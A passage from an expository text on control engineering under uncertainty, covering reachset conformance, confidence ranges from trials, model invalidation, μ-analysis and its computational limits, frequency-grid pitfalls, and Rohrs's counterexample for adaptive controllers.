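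Control engineers often work with reachable sets, which contain all the outputs a system can produce at a given time. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), safety properties transfer from a model to a target system exactly when the model's reachable set contains the target's at every time step in every test case. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses such models to build over-approximations systematically. Engineers then only have to check that the model's reachable set and the unsafe region do not overlap. But they cannot compute the reachable set of a physical system, so in practice they check that the model's set contains the measurements taken so far.

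Containing the outputs at each time separately is a fairly weak requirement. Suppose a model cart moves at a constant speed between 0 and 1 metre per second. It can be anywhere from 0 to 1 metre along the track after one second, and from 0 to 2 metres after two. A real cart moves 1 metre in the first second and then stops. Both positions lie within the model's ranges, which is enough to prove that the real cart stays out of a danger zone beyond 2 metres. But no single constant speed produces both positions, so a proof that a moving cart keeps moving would be correct for the model but wrong about the real cart.

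*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) sets out stricter conditions that would detect this. Trace conformance requires one run of the model to match all the measurements in a test. Simulation conformance requires that the model can reproduce every measured step from the system's measured state, so engineers must measure the full state and not only the output. All these conditions concern the recorded tests.

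### A range estimated from trials

Analysts can sometimes put a figure on how likely an estimated range is to contain the true value. Suppose that an event occurs with an unknown probability p, and let p̂ be the fraction of n trials in which it occurs. By Hoeffding's inequality,

$$P\bigl(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right side to 0.05 gives the margin for 95 percent confidence:

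$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 trials with 500 successes, ε is about 0.043, so the range is 0.457 to 0.543. The 95 percent refers to the procedure. If analysts repeated the whole experiment many times, at most about 5 percent of their ranges would exclude p.

Suilen and colleagues describe how such ranges turn a model learned from data into a class of models. If the model has 20 estimated probabilities, and each range has a 5 percent chance of missing the true value, the chance that at least one range is wrong could be as high as 100 percent. To be 95 percent confident that all 20 ranges are right, the analyst can allow each only a 0.25 percent chance of error. With 1,000 trials for each probability, this stricter limit widens the margin from 0.043 to 0.058.

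Narrow ranges require a lot of data, because halving the margin takes four times as many trials. Suppose each of the valve's signals arrives in 31 percent of trials. The valve meets its limit of 0.22 if p is below about 0.327, so the margin has to be less than 0.017, which takes roughly 6,500 trials.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that p does not change. Suppose the 1,000 trials took place over ten days, 100 a day, and the weather made all the trials on a given day succeed or all of them fail. Five good days and five bad ones would also give 500 successes. But there would be only ten independent trials, and the margin would be 0.43 instead of 0.043.

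Or suppose a sensor worked in the first 500 trials and then broke. The range from 0.457 to 0.543 would be correct for the average over the experiment, but the chance of success would now be zero. Anyone who looked at the order of the results would notice this, but they couldn't detect a change that happened after the last trial.

### Testing a class against data

Smith and Doyle wanted a way to test a class drawn around a nominal model. Their question is whether some model in the class, together with some permitted noise, could have produced the recorded data exactly. For a known input u and a measured output y, the test looks for an error Δ and a noise signal w that satisfy

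$$y = F(\Delta)\begin{pmatrix} w \\ u \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|\Delta\| \le 1,\quad \|w\| \le 1,$$

where F(Δ) is the response of the model with error Δ. If no such pair exists, the data have invalidated the class.

Suppose a device multiplies its input by a gain and adds noise. The class allows any gain within 10 percent of 2 and noise of up to 0.3 in either direction. For an input of 1, the output must lie between 1.5 and 2.5, so a reading of 2.6 invalidates the whole class. A reading of 2.15 is consistent with the class, but it could come from a gain of 2.15 with no noise or a gain of 2 with noise of 0.15. Smith and Doyle call the division of errors between noise and model "a poorly posed problem", and say that engineers in practice run many experiments to separate the two. An input of 10 would help here, because a gain of 2.15 would produce 21.5 and a gain of 2 would produce 20, each give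 or take 0.3.

A class can also fit each experiment separately but fail to fit them all together. Suppose that an input of 1 gives 1.55 and an input of 5 gives 11. The first reading requires a gain of at most 1.85 and the second a gain of at least 2.14. The class permits gains in both ranges, but no constant gain fits both readings. A wider class in which the gain may drift between experiments would fit them.

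The test needs no assumptions about the physical system because it concerns only what the models can produce, so if a class fails, the engineer knows that either the class or the data must be wrong. Smith and Doyle write that passing the test gives "some confidence, but little hard information", because an experiment that nobody has run yet might invalidate the class. For this reason, they consider "model validation" a misleading name.

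They also suggest using the test while a system is running. The calculation finds the smallest error and noise that would explain the latest data. If these grow slowly, a part may be wearing out, and a sudden jump may indicate a failure. This can warn engineers that the system has left the class for which they proved stability, though the warning may come too late to prevent harm.

Smith and Doyle's version uses measurements converted into frequencies. In *A Time-Domain Approach to Model Validation*, Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994) developed a test for measurements taken at successive moments, which is how experiments usually record them.

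More recently, Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan (2025), in *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification*, used the test to draw the class. Their optimistic method finds the smallest set of disturbances that could explain the data, and their pessimistic method finds a set large enough to contain every disturbance consistent with the data. Suppose a vehicle appears to be 0.3 metres off course and the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres. The wind pushed the vehicle between 0.2 and 0.4 metres, so the optimistic limit on the wind's push is 0.2 metres and the pessimistic limit is 0.4 metres. Without a limit on the sensor's error, a push of any size would be consistent with the data, so the pessimistic method could not set a limit.

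Adding data can raise the optimistic limit but never lower it. Even the pessimistic limit covers only disturbances that may already have occurred, so it may not cover a stronger wind in the future. Hühnerbein and colleagues argue that no amount of data can identify the true uncertainty, so they call a surviving class "unfalsified" rather than "validated".

A class that analysts draw to cover a data set will pass a test on the same data. A fair test needs new measurements, preferably from conditions in which the class seems most likely to fail. The 2020 method for functions with limited slope computes the bounds from old samples and then checks whether a new series of measurements falls within them.

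### Neighbourhoods around several models

Economists have combined the two strategies by starting with a few models and drawing a neighbourhood around each. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, call the original models structured because each has a carefully chosen form and a manageable number of parameters. The neighbouring models are unstructured, which means they need no scientific motivation and only have to be statistically close to a structured one. The aim is to separate doubt about which structured model is best from the suspicion that all are wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes the difference as one of trust, because only someone with the first kind of doubt relies on the set containing the correct model.

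Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give the example of a policy maker who has several climate models and fears that none is correct. They derive a family of decision rules from axioms about rational preference. In the most tractable one, which Hansen and Sargent proposed, the value of an action f is

$$V(f) = \min_{p}\left\{\int u(f)\,dp + \lambda \min_{q \in Q} R(p\,\|\,q)\right\}.$$

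Q is the set of structured models, u measures how good each outcome is, and p ranges over all probability distributions. R is relative entropy, which measures how far p departs from q and is zero when they are the same. The rule evaluates an action by its worst expected value over all p, after adding a penalty for moving away from the structured models. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call the unstructured models a "protective belt". A small λ keeps the penalty low, which represents a strong fear that the structured models are wrong. As λ grows without limit, the unstructured models stop affecting the result, and the rule takes the worst expected value over Q alone, as decision makers do with credal sets (closed convex sets of distributions).

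For example, suppose the chance of harm is 0.1 under one structured model and 0.2 under another, and harm is a loss of one unit. With no belt, the action has an expected loss of 0.2 under the worse model. The figure rises to 0.208 with λ = 10 and to 0.295 with λ = 1. These figures rank actions but do not bound the chance of harm. To get a bound, the analyst has to set a limit on the neighbourhood. If she admits every distribution with a relative entropy of at most 0.01 from one of the two models, the chance of harm can be as high as 0.258. With a limit of 0.1, it can reach 0.395.

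The belt does not protect against an event that has probability zero in every structured model. Relative entropy is infinite if p gives a positive probability to something that q rules out, so such an event has probability zero throughout the belt, however small λ is. If all the models of the radar station at Thule had ruled out echoes from the moon, neighbourhoods of this kind would have ruled them out too.

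### The cost of a larger class

Enlarging a class can only raise the chance that it contains the real system and worsen its worst case. The valve example shows how quickly the worst case can worsen. The table gives the highest chance of harm in eight classes when the permitted limit is 0.22.

| Assumption about the two signals | Each p between 0.30 and 0.32 | Each p between 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
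| Independent, same probability | 0.218 | 0.25 |
| Independent, probabilities may differ | 0.224 | 0.49 |
| May be dependent, same probability | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| May be dependent, probabilities may differ | 0.32 | 0.70 |

Only the smallest class meets the limit. A class fails if it allows the two probabilities to differ by as little as 0.02 or the signals to affect each other. Unless an engineer can rule out both possibilities, they have no proof that the valve is safe, although the real valve may well be.

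Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that people who allow for too many ways a model could be wrong may find little of value to say about the decision. Hansen and Sargent show how this can happen by accident. To keep plans consistent over time, theorists often enlarge a set of models until it contains every combination of its members' short-term probabilities. When the original set already includes entropy neighbourhoods, the enlarged set includes almost any model, and the decisions become "implausibly cautious". Hansen and Sargent avoid this problem by penalizing distant models instead of enlarging the set.

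Better information can shrink the class without making it less credible that the real system belongs to it. Adams and colleagues note that using the known structure of the uncertainty makes the analysis less conservative. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018) uses measurements to reject some of the blood-pressure models that a controller for an anaesthetic would otherwise have to allow for. The gain is real if the rejected models were wrong for this patient and the patient does not later change in a way that makes one of them right.

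It also helps to look at the model that produces the worst case. Hansen and Sargent recommend accepting a worst-case analysis only if the worst case is believable, a check that the statistician Irving Good proposed in 1952. In the worst case for the valve with dependent signals, the closing signal fails every time the opening signal arrives. Engineers can inspect the wiring to see whether anything could cause that. If nothing could, they have a reason to exclude the model, but they still have to decide how much dependence to allow.

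## Proving stability for every system within a bound

The valve had only one or two unknown numbers, so a little algebra was enough to find its worst case. An aircraft can have dozens of uncertain parameters, as well as unmodelled dynamics, and its engineers usually care most about stability. Control engineers use a general method called μ-analysis (after the Greek letter mu) to describe such a class of systems and prove that every system in it is stable. It extends an older result, the small-gain theorem, by using what engineers know about where the uncertainty lies.

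### Feedback and stability

In a feedback loop, a controller measures what a system is doing, compares this with a target and acts on the difference. The loop is stable if the effects of a disturbance die out. Feedback can cause instability because corrections take time to work. A correction that comes late enough pushes the system in the direction it is already moving.

Engineers describe each component by its transfer function, which gives its response to waves of different frequencies. One example, from NASA's *Lecture 4* (2025) for a workshop on robust control, is

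$$G(s) = \frac{5}{s+2}.$$

The transfer function 5/(s + 2) represents the equation dy/dt = −2y + 5u, where u is the input and y the output. Replacing s with jω, where j is the square root of −1 and ω is the frequency in radians per second, gives a complex number. Its size is the gain, the factor by which the system multiplies the height of a wave, and its angle is the phase shift, which measures how far the output lags behind the input. The gain is 2.5 for very slow waves but only 0.025 at 200 radians per second.

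A feedback controller subtracts the measured output from the target. If a wave passes through the controller and the system and comes back the same size but upside down, the subtraction flips it back and it goes around again unchanged. The loop then oscillates forever without outside input, as another of NASA's examples does at 3.77 radians per second. When parameters change gradually, a stable loop can become unstable only by passing through a point where some wave sustains itself this way (a constant deviation counts as a wave of frequency zero). So if a connected class contains a stable nominal model, we can prove that every system in it is stable by showing that none has a self-sustaining wave at any frequency.

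### Pulling the uncertainty out of the equations

The proof requires engineers to separate what they know from what they don't. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, illustrate this with a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with a damper of strength c and an applied force F:

$$m\ddot y + c\dot y + k y = F.$$

Suppose the engineer knows each parameter to within 10 percent. She writes the stiffness as k = k̄(1 + 0.1δₖ), where k̄ is the nominal value and δₖ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The spring's force then has a known part, k̄y, and an unknown part, δₖ times 0.1k̄y. She treats the unknown part as a signal that leaves the known equations as zₖ = 0.1k̄y, passes through a box that multiplies it by δₖ, and returns as wₖ. After she has done the same for the mass and the damper, the equation is

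$$\bar m\ddot y + \bar c\dot y + \bar k y = F - w_m - w_c - w_k.$$

Everything on the left is now known, and all the uncertainty is in the three boxes that produce the w signals.

Unmodelled dynamics get a box too. If a motor supplies the force, the engineer can multiply its nominal response by 1 + WΔ, as in the previous section, with the weight W limiting the relative error at each frequency. Collecting the boxes gives a block-diagonal matrix:

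$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} \delta_m & & & \\ & \delta_c & & \\ & & \delta_k & \\ & & & \Delta_{\text{motor}} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The empty places are zeros because an error in the spring's stiffness depends only on the spring's own signal, not on what the motor is doing. The known equations, the weights and the controller together form a second system, M. Signals pass from M through Δ and back to M, so the uncertain system is now a feedback loop between a known part and an unknown part. Even when engineers connect many components in this way, the known parts combine into one M and the unknown parts into one Δ.

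The membership assumption is now that the real system behaves like M connected to some linear Δ with this pattern of zeros, and that the real errors stay within the weights at every frequency.

### The small-gain theorem

Write ‖M‖∞ for the highest gain that M has at any frequency, and suppose for now that M and Δ each have one input and one output. If M is stable, the small-gain theorem is

$$\|M\|_\infty \le 1 \iff \text{the loop is stable for every stable } \Delta \text{ with } \|\Delta\|_\infty < 1.$$

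One direction is intuitive. If the gain of M is at most 1 and the gain of Δ is below 1, every wave shrinks each time it goes around the loop, so none can persist.

For the other direction, suppose the gain of M exceeds 1 at some frequency ω₀. A Δ whose response at that frequency is 1/M(jω₀) would return the wave to its starting point unchanged. This response has magnitude less than 1, so it is within the theorem's bound, and NASA shows that a fixed gain followed by a suitable delay produces it. A failed test therefore gives engineers a specific unstable model that they can examine in a more detailed simulation.

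NASA applies the theorem to the system 5/(s + 2), with the weight

$$W(s) = \frac{s+2}{0.01s+20}.$$

This weight allows a relative error of 10 percent for slow waves, about 100 percent at 20 radians per second and about 1,000 percent at 200. Here M is −WT, where T = GK/(1 + GK) and K is the controller. With a slow controller, which responds to changes up to about 6 radians per second, the highest gain of M is 0.3, so the loop stays stable even if the errors are 3.3 times as large as the weight allows.

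A faster controller responds up to about 30 radians per second. Its nominal loop is stable and could tolerate an extra phase shift of 76 degrees, but the gain of M reaches 1.42 at 199 radians per second. NASA constructs an error with a gain of only 0.70 that makes the loop oscillate about 32 times a second. The faster controller depends on the model at frequencies where the engineers hardly know how the system responds.

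When M has several inputs and outputs, its response at each frequency is a matrix, and the gain depends on the mixture of inputs. The small-gain theorem still holds if the gain at each frequency is taken to be the matrix's largest singular value, written σ̄(M), which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can multiply a vector's length. But the "only if" half now depends on allowing Δ to be any matrix of the permitted size, including one that mixes signals from unrelated components.

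A bound that includes physically impossible errors can make a system appear much less robust than it is. NASA's *Lecture 7* (2025) gives an example with two channels, in which the second input strongly affects the first output but the first input does not affect the second output. If Δ can be any matrix, an error of size 0.196 can destabilize the loop. That Δ makes the first input affect the second output, and the lecture leaves the engineer to judge whether this is physically possible. If it is not, and each channel has only its own error in gain and phase, the loop stays stable even if the two gains change to almost any positive values.

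### The structured singular value

John Doyle introduced a measure in 1982 that takes the pattern of zeros into account. For a matrix M and a set **Δ** of matrices with a given pattern, the structured singular value is

$$\mu_{\mathbf\Delta}(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\bar\sigma(\Delta) : \Delta \in \mathbf\Delta,\ \det(I - M\Delta) = 0\}},$$

or zero if no Δ in the set makes the determinant zero. When det(I − MΔ) is zero, the matrix I − MΔ is singular, which means that some non-zero signal satisfies x = MΔx. That signal goes once around the loop and comes back unchanged. So μ is one over the size of the smallest permitted error that lets a wave sustain itself. If M is stable, the loop is stable for every Δ with this pattern and size at most 1 exactly when μ is below 1 at every frequency.

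Consider a loop in which, at every frequency,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 0.04 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest singular value of M is 4, so an engineer who ignores the structure of Δ can guarantee stability only for errors smaller than 1/4. This limit is exact if Δ can be any matrix, because I − MΔ becomes singular for a Δ whose only effect is to send the first signal to the second channel with a gain of 1/4. Δ shrinks the signal to a quarter of its size, and M multiplies it by 4.

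Now suppose the errors come from two separate components, so that Δ has two independent complex numbers δ₁ and δ₂ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$\det(I - M\Delta) = \det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -4\delta_2 \\ -0.04\,\delta_1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - 0.16\,\delta_1\delta_2.$$

This is zero only if δ₁δ₂ = 6.25, which requires at least one error to have size 2.5 or more. So μ is 1/2.5, or 0.4, and the guarantee covers all errors smaller than 2.5, ten times the earlier limit. A signal now has to pass through both components to return to its starting point, and M multiplies it by 4 in one direction but by only 0.04 in the other.

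In this example the determinant was easy to solve. For larger systems, engineers rely on a scaling matrix D, which amounts to measuring the signals in different units. Here D = diag(0.1, 1) gives

$$DMD^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose largest singular value is 0.4. A change of units cannot affect stability, and it leaves a diagonal Δ exactly as it was, because DΔD⁻¹ = Δ. The small-gain theorem therefore applies to the rescaled matrix and proves stability for every pair of errors below 2.5. The scaling would change a Δ with entries off the diagonal. In the new units, the leak between channels that was dangerous at 0.25 has a size of 2.5.

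Taking structure into account does not always help. Doyle's 1978 example of a spinning satellite, which NASA also uses, has two control channels. If their gains are wrong by fractions δ₁ and δ₂, each smaller than 100 percent, the loop is stable exactly when

$$1 + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + 101\,\delta_1\delta_2 > 0.$$

If only one gain is varied at a time, the satellite tolerates any error in this range. But if one gain is 10 percent too high and the other 10 percent too low, the left side is −0.01 and the loop is unstable. The small-gain theorem gives a limit of 0.0995 for this system, and two opposite errors of that size bring the left side to zero, even with no leak between the channels. Testing each channel separately checks only a few models in the class, all of them stable.

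The pattern can also require entries to be equal or real. In the two-by-two example, suppose the entry 0.04 were −0.04 and both errors came from one real parameter δ that appears twice. The determinant is then 1 + 0.16δ², which is never zero for real δ, so μ is zero and no value of δ destabilizes the loop. An analysis that treats the two appearances as independent, or lets δ be complex, still gives 0.4. Mushtaq, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Structured Singular Value of a Repeated Complex Full-Block Uncertainty*, found this kind of conservatism in studies of fluid flow, where earlier researchers had replaced one repeated block of uncertainty with several independent blocks because their software could not represent the repetition.

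Engineers who study power grids face a similar choice about how the grid's inductance and resistance vary. They can assume that the ratio between the two stays constant or let it change, and *Generalized Nyquist Criterion Limitations and Misconceptions for Frequency Domain Stability Analysis* (2026) covers both cases. It also recommends looking at the frequencies where μ comes closest to 1, because a better model or a refined controller would help most there.

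### Why software computes bounds

For most systems with many uncertainties, nobody can calculate μ exactly in reasonable time. Checking every combination of extreme values doesn't solve the problem, because 30 uncertain parameters have more than a billion combinations and the worst case may lie between the extremes, as it did for the valve.

Braatz, Young and colleagues proved in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* (1994) that computing μ is NP-hard when some or all of the uncertain quantities are real. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem without its running time growing explosively with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof starts with a problem already known to be hard, maximizing a quadratic function when each variable is limited to a range. It turns the ranges into uncertainties and the function into a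 performance requirement on the system, so a fast method for computing μ would also solve the quadratic problem quickly. Toker and Özbay later proved that computing μ is also NP-hard when all the uncertainties are complex.

Even approximating μ can be hard. *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* (Fu, 1997) starts from a logical formula with true-or-false variables and constructs a matrix M for which μ is zero exactly when no assignment of the variables makes the formula true. An algorithm that always gave an upper bound no more than a million times μ would return zero exactly when μ was zero. It would therefore decide whether the formula can be made true, which is an NP-hard problem. The same argument works for any other factor, but it applies only to real uncertainties and only to the worst cases.

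The outlook is better for complex uncertainties. Every permitted scaling gives an upper bound, and software looks for the best one:

$$\mu_{\mathbf\Delta}(M) \le \min_{D} \bar\sigma(DMD^{-1}).$$

The search is manageable because the condition σ̄(DMD⁻¹) < β is equivalent to requiring that M\*XM − β²X be negative definite, where X = D\*D and the star means the conjugate transpose. The set of X that satisfy this is convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at a local optimum. Anyone can check the D it finds by computing a single singular value. Fu reports in *Approximation of Complex µ* that the bound was within 20 percent of μ in simulations by Doyle and colleagues. In the worst case, the ratio of the bound to μ grows at most in proportion to the size of the matrix.

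Finding a Δ that makes I − MΔ singular gives a lower bound on μ. *A power method for the structured singular value* (Packard, Fan and Doyle, 1988) describes a search for such a Δ that repeatedly multiplies vectors by M and adjusts them to fit the pattern of Δ. The correct μ is always one of the points where the iteration can settle, but there are usually others, so the search may miss the smallest dangerous error.

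### Reading the gap

If the upper bound on μ is below 1 at every frequency, every system in the class is stable. A lower bound above 1 at any frequency provides a counterexample, a member of the class that is not stable. Software often reports the stability margin, which is one over the peak value of μ. A margin of 2 means that the loop stays stable under errors up to twice as large as the class allows. One over the peak of the upper bound on μ is therefore a lower bound on the margin.

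NASA gives the example of a flexible structure that resonates at 13 radians per second. The class allows errors of up to 20 percent in the resonant frequency and in the damping. One controller contains a notch filter, which suppresses signals close to 13 radians per second. This controller's margin lies between 0.1858 and 0.1874 of the allowed error, so the loop is stable for errors up to about 3.7 percent. Just beyond that limit, the software finds a combination that makes the loop unstable: a resonance at 12.5 radians per second with slightly less damping. The filter works only if the resonance is very close to its nominal frequency. A slower controller without the notch has a margin of about 3.17, so it tolerates errors of about 63 percent, even though its nominal loop tolerates less extra phase shift (55 degrees instead of 65).

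The gap between 0.1858 and 0.1874 does not matter in practice, because the whole interval is below 1. If the bounds on the margin were 0.8 and 1.3, the engineer would have neither a proof nor a counterexample for the class. Better scalings might raise the 0.8, and a longer search might find a smaller dangerous error and lower the 1.3. The search tends to perform poorly when most of the uncertainties are real-valued. Neither bound measures how likely the dangerous combinations are, which is the subject of probabilistic μ-analysis.

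Guerrero, Lakshminarayanan and Rojas (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Structured Singular Values*, estimate the lower bound from experiments on a system, without a model of it. In their simulations, the results were close to those of a standard model-based method. Their method is a good way to find out that a loop is fragile, but a lower bound cannot prove that a loop is robust, however many experiments are run.

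The same methods can prove properties other than stability. Suppose an engineer wants to show that the gain from a target signal to the tracking error always stays below some limit. By the small-gain theorem, this holds exactly when the system would remain stable with a fictitious uncertainty of a suitable size connected between the error and the target. She can therefore add this uncertainty to Δ as another block and test for stability again. In a NASA example with one uncertain parameter and two sources of unmodelled dynamics, the gain is 1.13 in the nominal model and between 2.160 and 2.164 in the worst case in the class.

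### When the proof covers only a grid of frequencies

The condition on μ has to hold at infinitely many frequencies, but engineers have traditionally computed bounds on a finite grid of frequencies and taken the worst. The upper bound at each grid frequency covers every Δ in the class, but the computation doesn't cover the frequencies in between. A result that looks like a proof for the whole class is therefore partly a check of finitely many cases.

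MathWorks' *Getting Reliable Estimates of Robustness Margins*, from the makers of the engineering software MATLAB, shows how badly this can go wrong. The example is a mass on a spring with m = k = 1, in which the damping c can be anywhere from 0 to 2. A self-sustaining wave of frequency ω requires

$$1 - \omega^2 + jc\omega = 0,$$

which holds only if ω = 1 and c = 0. So the class contains one system that oscillates for ever, the one with no damping, and the true margin is 1. At any frequency other than 1, no value of c sustains a wave and the margin is infinite.

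The software reported a guaranteed margin of more than 5,000 when it used a grid of 40 frequencies between 0.1 and 10. The frequencies were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so the critical frequency, 1, fell halfway between the 20th and the 21st. MathWorks notes that a denser grid would not help unless it included 1. A grid of 41 points would have included it by luck, but engineers do not know the critical frequency of a real system in advance.

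Such jumps arise when all the uncertainties are real. If they are complex, μ varies continuously with frequency, and a dense enough grid normally gives a good estimate, but a lightly damped structure can have a peak narrow enough to fall between two grid points. The Python package that Adams and colleagues describe handles complex uncertainties and tests the upper bound on a grid, so its users must choose the frequencies carefully.

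One remedy is to add a small amount of unmodelled dynamics to each real parameter, which turns the jump into a peak of finite width. MathWorks narrowed the range of c to between 0.05 and 1.95 and added an unknown system with a gain of at most 0.05, which together cover the original range. The 40-point grid then gave a margin of 2.36, still much too high, and a 200-point grid gave about 1.003. If the margin falls sharply after this addition, MathWorks recommends trusting the lower figure, because the higher one holds only if a component has no unmodelled dynamics.

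Other methods don't use a grid. A scaling that proves μ < 1 at one frequency with some room to spare also works at nearby frequencies, because M changes smoothly. Software can calculate how far the proof extends and continue from there until the intervals cover every frequency. *Efficient Computation of a Guaranteed Robustness Margin* (2005) combines upper bounds that hold over whole intervals with a way of eliminating intervals where μ is below a threshold. MATLAB used grids until 2016. According to MathWorks' *How is it guaranteed that ROBSTAB finds the worst-case stability margin* (2019), later versions try to certify whole intervals that together cover every frequency. On the spring example, the newer algorithm finds the correct margin of 1 and identifies zero damping as the cause. Users who supply their own list of frequencies lose the guarantee.

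Packard and Doyle describe another approach for systems that change in discrete steps, which treats frequency as one more complex uncertainty with a size of at most 1. A single μ test on a constant matrix then covers all frequencies. But the usual upper bound then requires a single scaling that works at every frequency, and such a scaling may not exist even when the system is robust.

Grids over the other parameters can also be easy to overlook. *Satellite Dynamics Toolbox Library* (2023) analyses how accurately a satellite can point while its solar array turns. One analysis included the array's angle in Δ, and the software took 5.5 seconds to compute an upper bound on μ for frequencies up to 2 radians per second. Another fixed the angle at 72 values, one every 5 degrees, and computing the upper bounds took about 200 seconds. The bounds hardly varied from one angle to the next, so a problem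 at an intermediate angle is unlikely, but only the analysis with the angle in Δ could rule it out.

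## Control proofs and the dynamics they left out

A bound on μ that holds at every frequency still covers only the errors that engineers have included in Δ. Control engineers learned in the early 1980s how much an omission can matter, shortly after theorists had proved that some self-adjusting controllers were stable for very large classes of systems.

### Adaptive controllers and Rohrs's counterexample

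An adaptive controller changes its own settings while it runs. In a simple version, engineers choose a reference model that responds to commands in the way they would like the real system, or plant, to respond. The controller applies an input u and adjusts two settings:

$$u = k_y y + k_r r, \qquad \frac{dk_y}{dt} = -e\,y, \qquad \frac{dk_r}{dt} = -e\,r.$$

Here y is the plant's measured output, r is the command, and e is the difference between y and the reference model's output. The designer doesn't need to know the plant's coefficients in advance.

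By 1980 several groups had proved that controllers of this kind are stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) point out in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that all the proofs made the same restrictive assumption, which was that the designer knew the plant's relative degree and an upper limit on its number of poles. The relative degree is the number of poles minus the number of zeros. Poles are the values of s at which the denominator of the plant's transfer function is zero, and zeros are the values at which the numerator is zero. The proofs covered a whole class of plants, since the coefficients of the transfer function could still take infinitely many values. But every extra pole adds as much as 90 degrees of phase lag at high frequencies, where models of physical systems are least accurate.

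In the counterexample, the designer believes that the plant is 2/(s + 1), and the reference model is 3/(s + 3). The real plant is

$$G(s) = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

The second factor is the unmodelled dynamics. Its poles, at −15 ± 2j, are about 15 times as fast as the modelled one, so it hardly affects slow signals. However, it raises the relative degree from 1 to 3, which puts the plant outside the class. In the designer's model, the loop is stable however negative k_y becomes. In the real loop, self-sustaining waves satisfy

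$$s^3 + 31s^2 + 259s + 229 - 458k_y = 0,$$

and a little algebra shows that the loop becomes unstable once k_y falls below about −17, where it oscillates at 16.1 radians per second.

Rohrs and colleagues started their simulations from safe settings, with k_y at −0.65. A command of 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t made the system unstable within 20 seconds. At that frequency the plant's output lags by 180 degrees, so the adaptation reinforced the error. A slightly larger wave at 8 radians per second did not make it unstable, which suggests that designers could avoid the problem by restricting commands.

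They can't restrict disturbances in the same way. With a constant command of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t in the measured output, the system seemed to settle for several hundred seconds, but k_y was drifting downwards and eventually made the loop unstable. The adjustment rule causes this drift because a ripple of height a in the measurement appears in both y and e, which adds a²/2 to the average of their product, whatever the ripple's frequency. Rohrs and colleagues found that even a tiny disturbance will eventually cause instability if it persists, and that the time this takes is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size. A constant disturbance had the same effect.

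None of this refuted the theorems, which assumed a known relative degree and no disturbances. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should use the published algorithms only where they had a safe fallback, such as a backup controller known to be stable.

### Repairs to the adaptive laws

Karl Johan Åström, whose commentary the journal printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, blamed the commands more than the algorithms. A constant command provides enough information to determine one setting, but the controller was adjusting two. In the example, the steady output equals the command whenever 2k_r = 1 − 2k_y. The pairs (k_y, k_r) = (−1, 1.5), (−10, 10.5) and (−20, 20.5) all satisfy this equation, so the controller can drift from the first to the last, which makes the real loop unstable, without any lasting error to correct it.

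Åström proposed adding a slow and sufficiently large wave to the command, or stopping adaptation when the command carries too little information. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that informative commands help, but noted that the waves that had destabilized their system also counted as informative by the usual measure. The information has to come at low frequencies, where the model is accurate.

Other engineers changed the adjustment rule. One of the simplest changes, called σ-modification, continually pulls the estimated parameter back towards zero so that it cannot drift without limit. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) explains that the effect of a disturbance then stays bounded, and that without disturbances the system converges at a rate the designer can choose. But the bound on the remaining error is proportional to the size of the true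 parameter, which is unknown, so the designer cannot calculate the bound in advance. The estimate also no longer reliably indicates the parameter's true value.

Another change, called projection, keeps the setting within fixed limits. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) that projection keeps all signals bounded under any bounded command, for a class of plants that includes Rohrs's. The proof assumes that the designer knows a range for the slow pole and that the loop is stable for every pole in that range when the setting is held at its lower limit.

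Suppose the designer of Rohrs's system knows that the slow pole lies between −1 and 1. The conditions in the paper then allow a limit on the size of k_y between 2 and about 13. The lower bound leaves enough room to match the reference model, and the upper bound keeps the fast poles from destabilizing the loop. If the unmodelled factor had two poles at −3 instead, the limit would have to be above 2 and below 1.3, so the theorem would give no guarantee. The designer therefore still has to know something about the "unmodelled" dynamics. The theorem also assumes no disturbances, and the bounded signals it guarantees may still be far from their targets.

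*Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, notes that finding practically useful stability margins for adaptive systems remained an open problem long after the 1980s. It offers a solution for linear plants whose full state can be measured.

Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, adds a more general difficulty. A model fitted to a plant's behaviour under one controller may be good enough only for a limited range of other controllers. An adaptive algorithm can therefore use its current model to choose a new controller for which that model is no longer good enough. The change of controller then makes the membership assumption fail, although the plant has not changed.

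### Optimal controllers with no guaranteed margin

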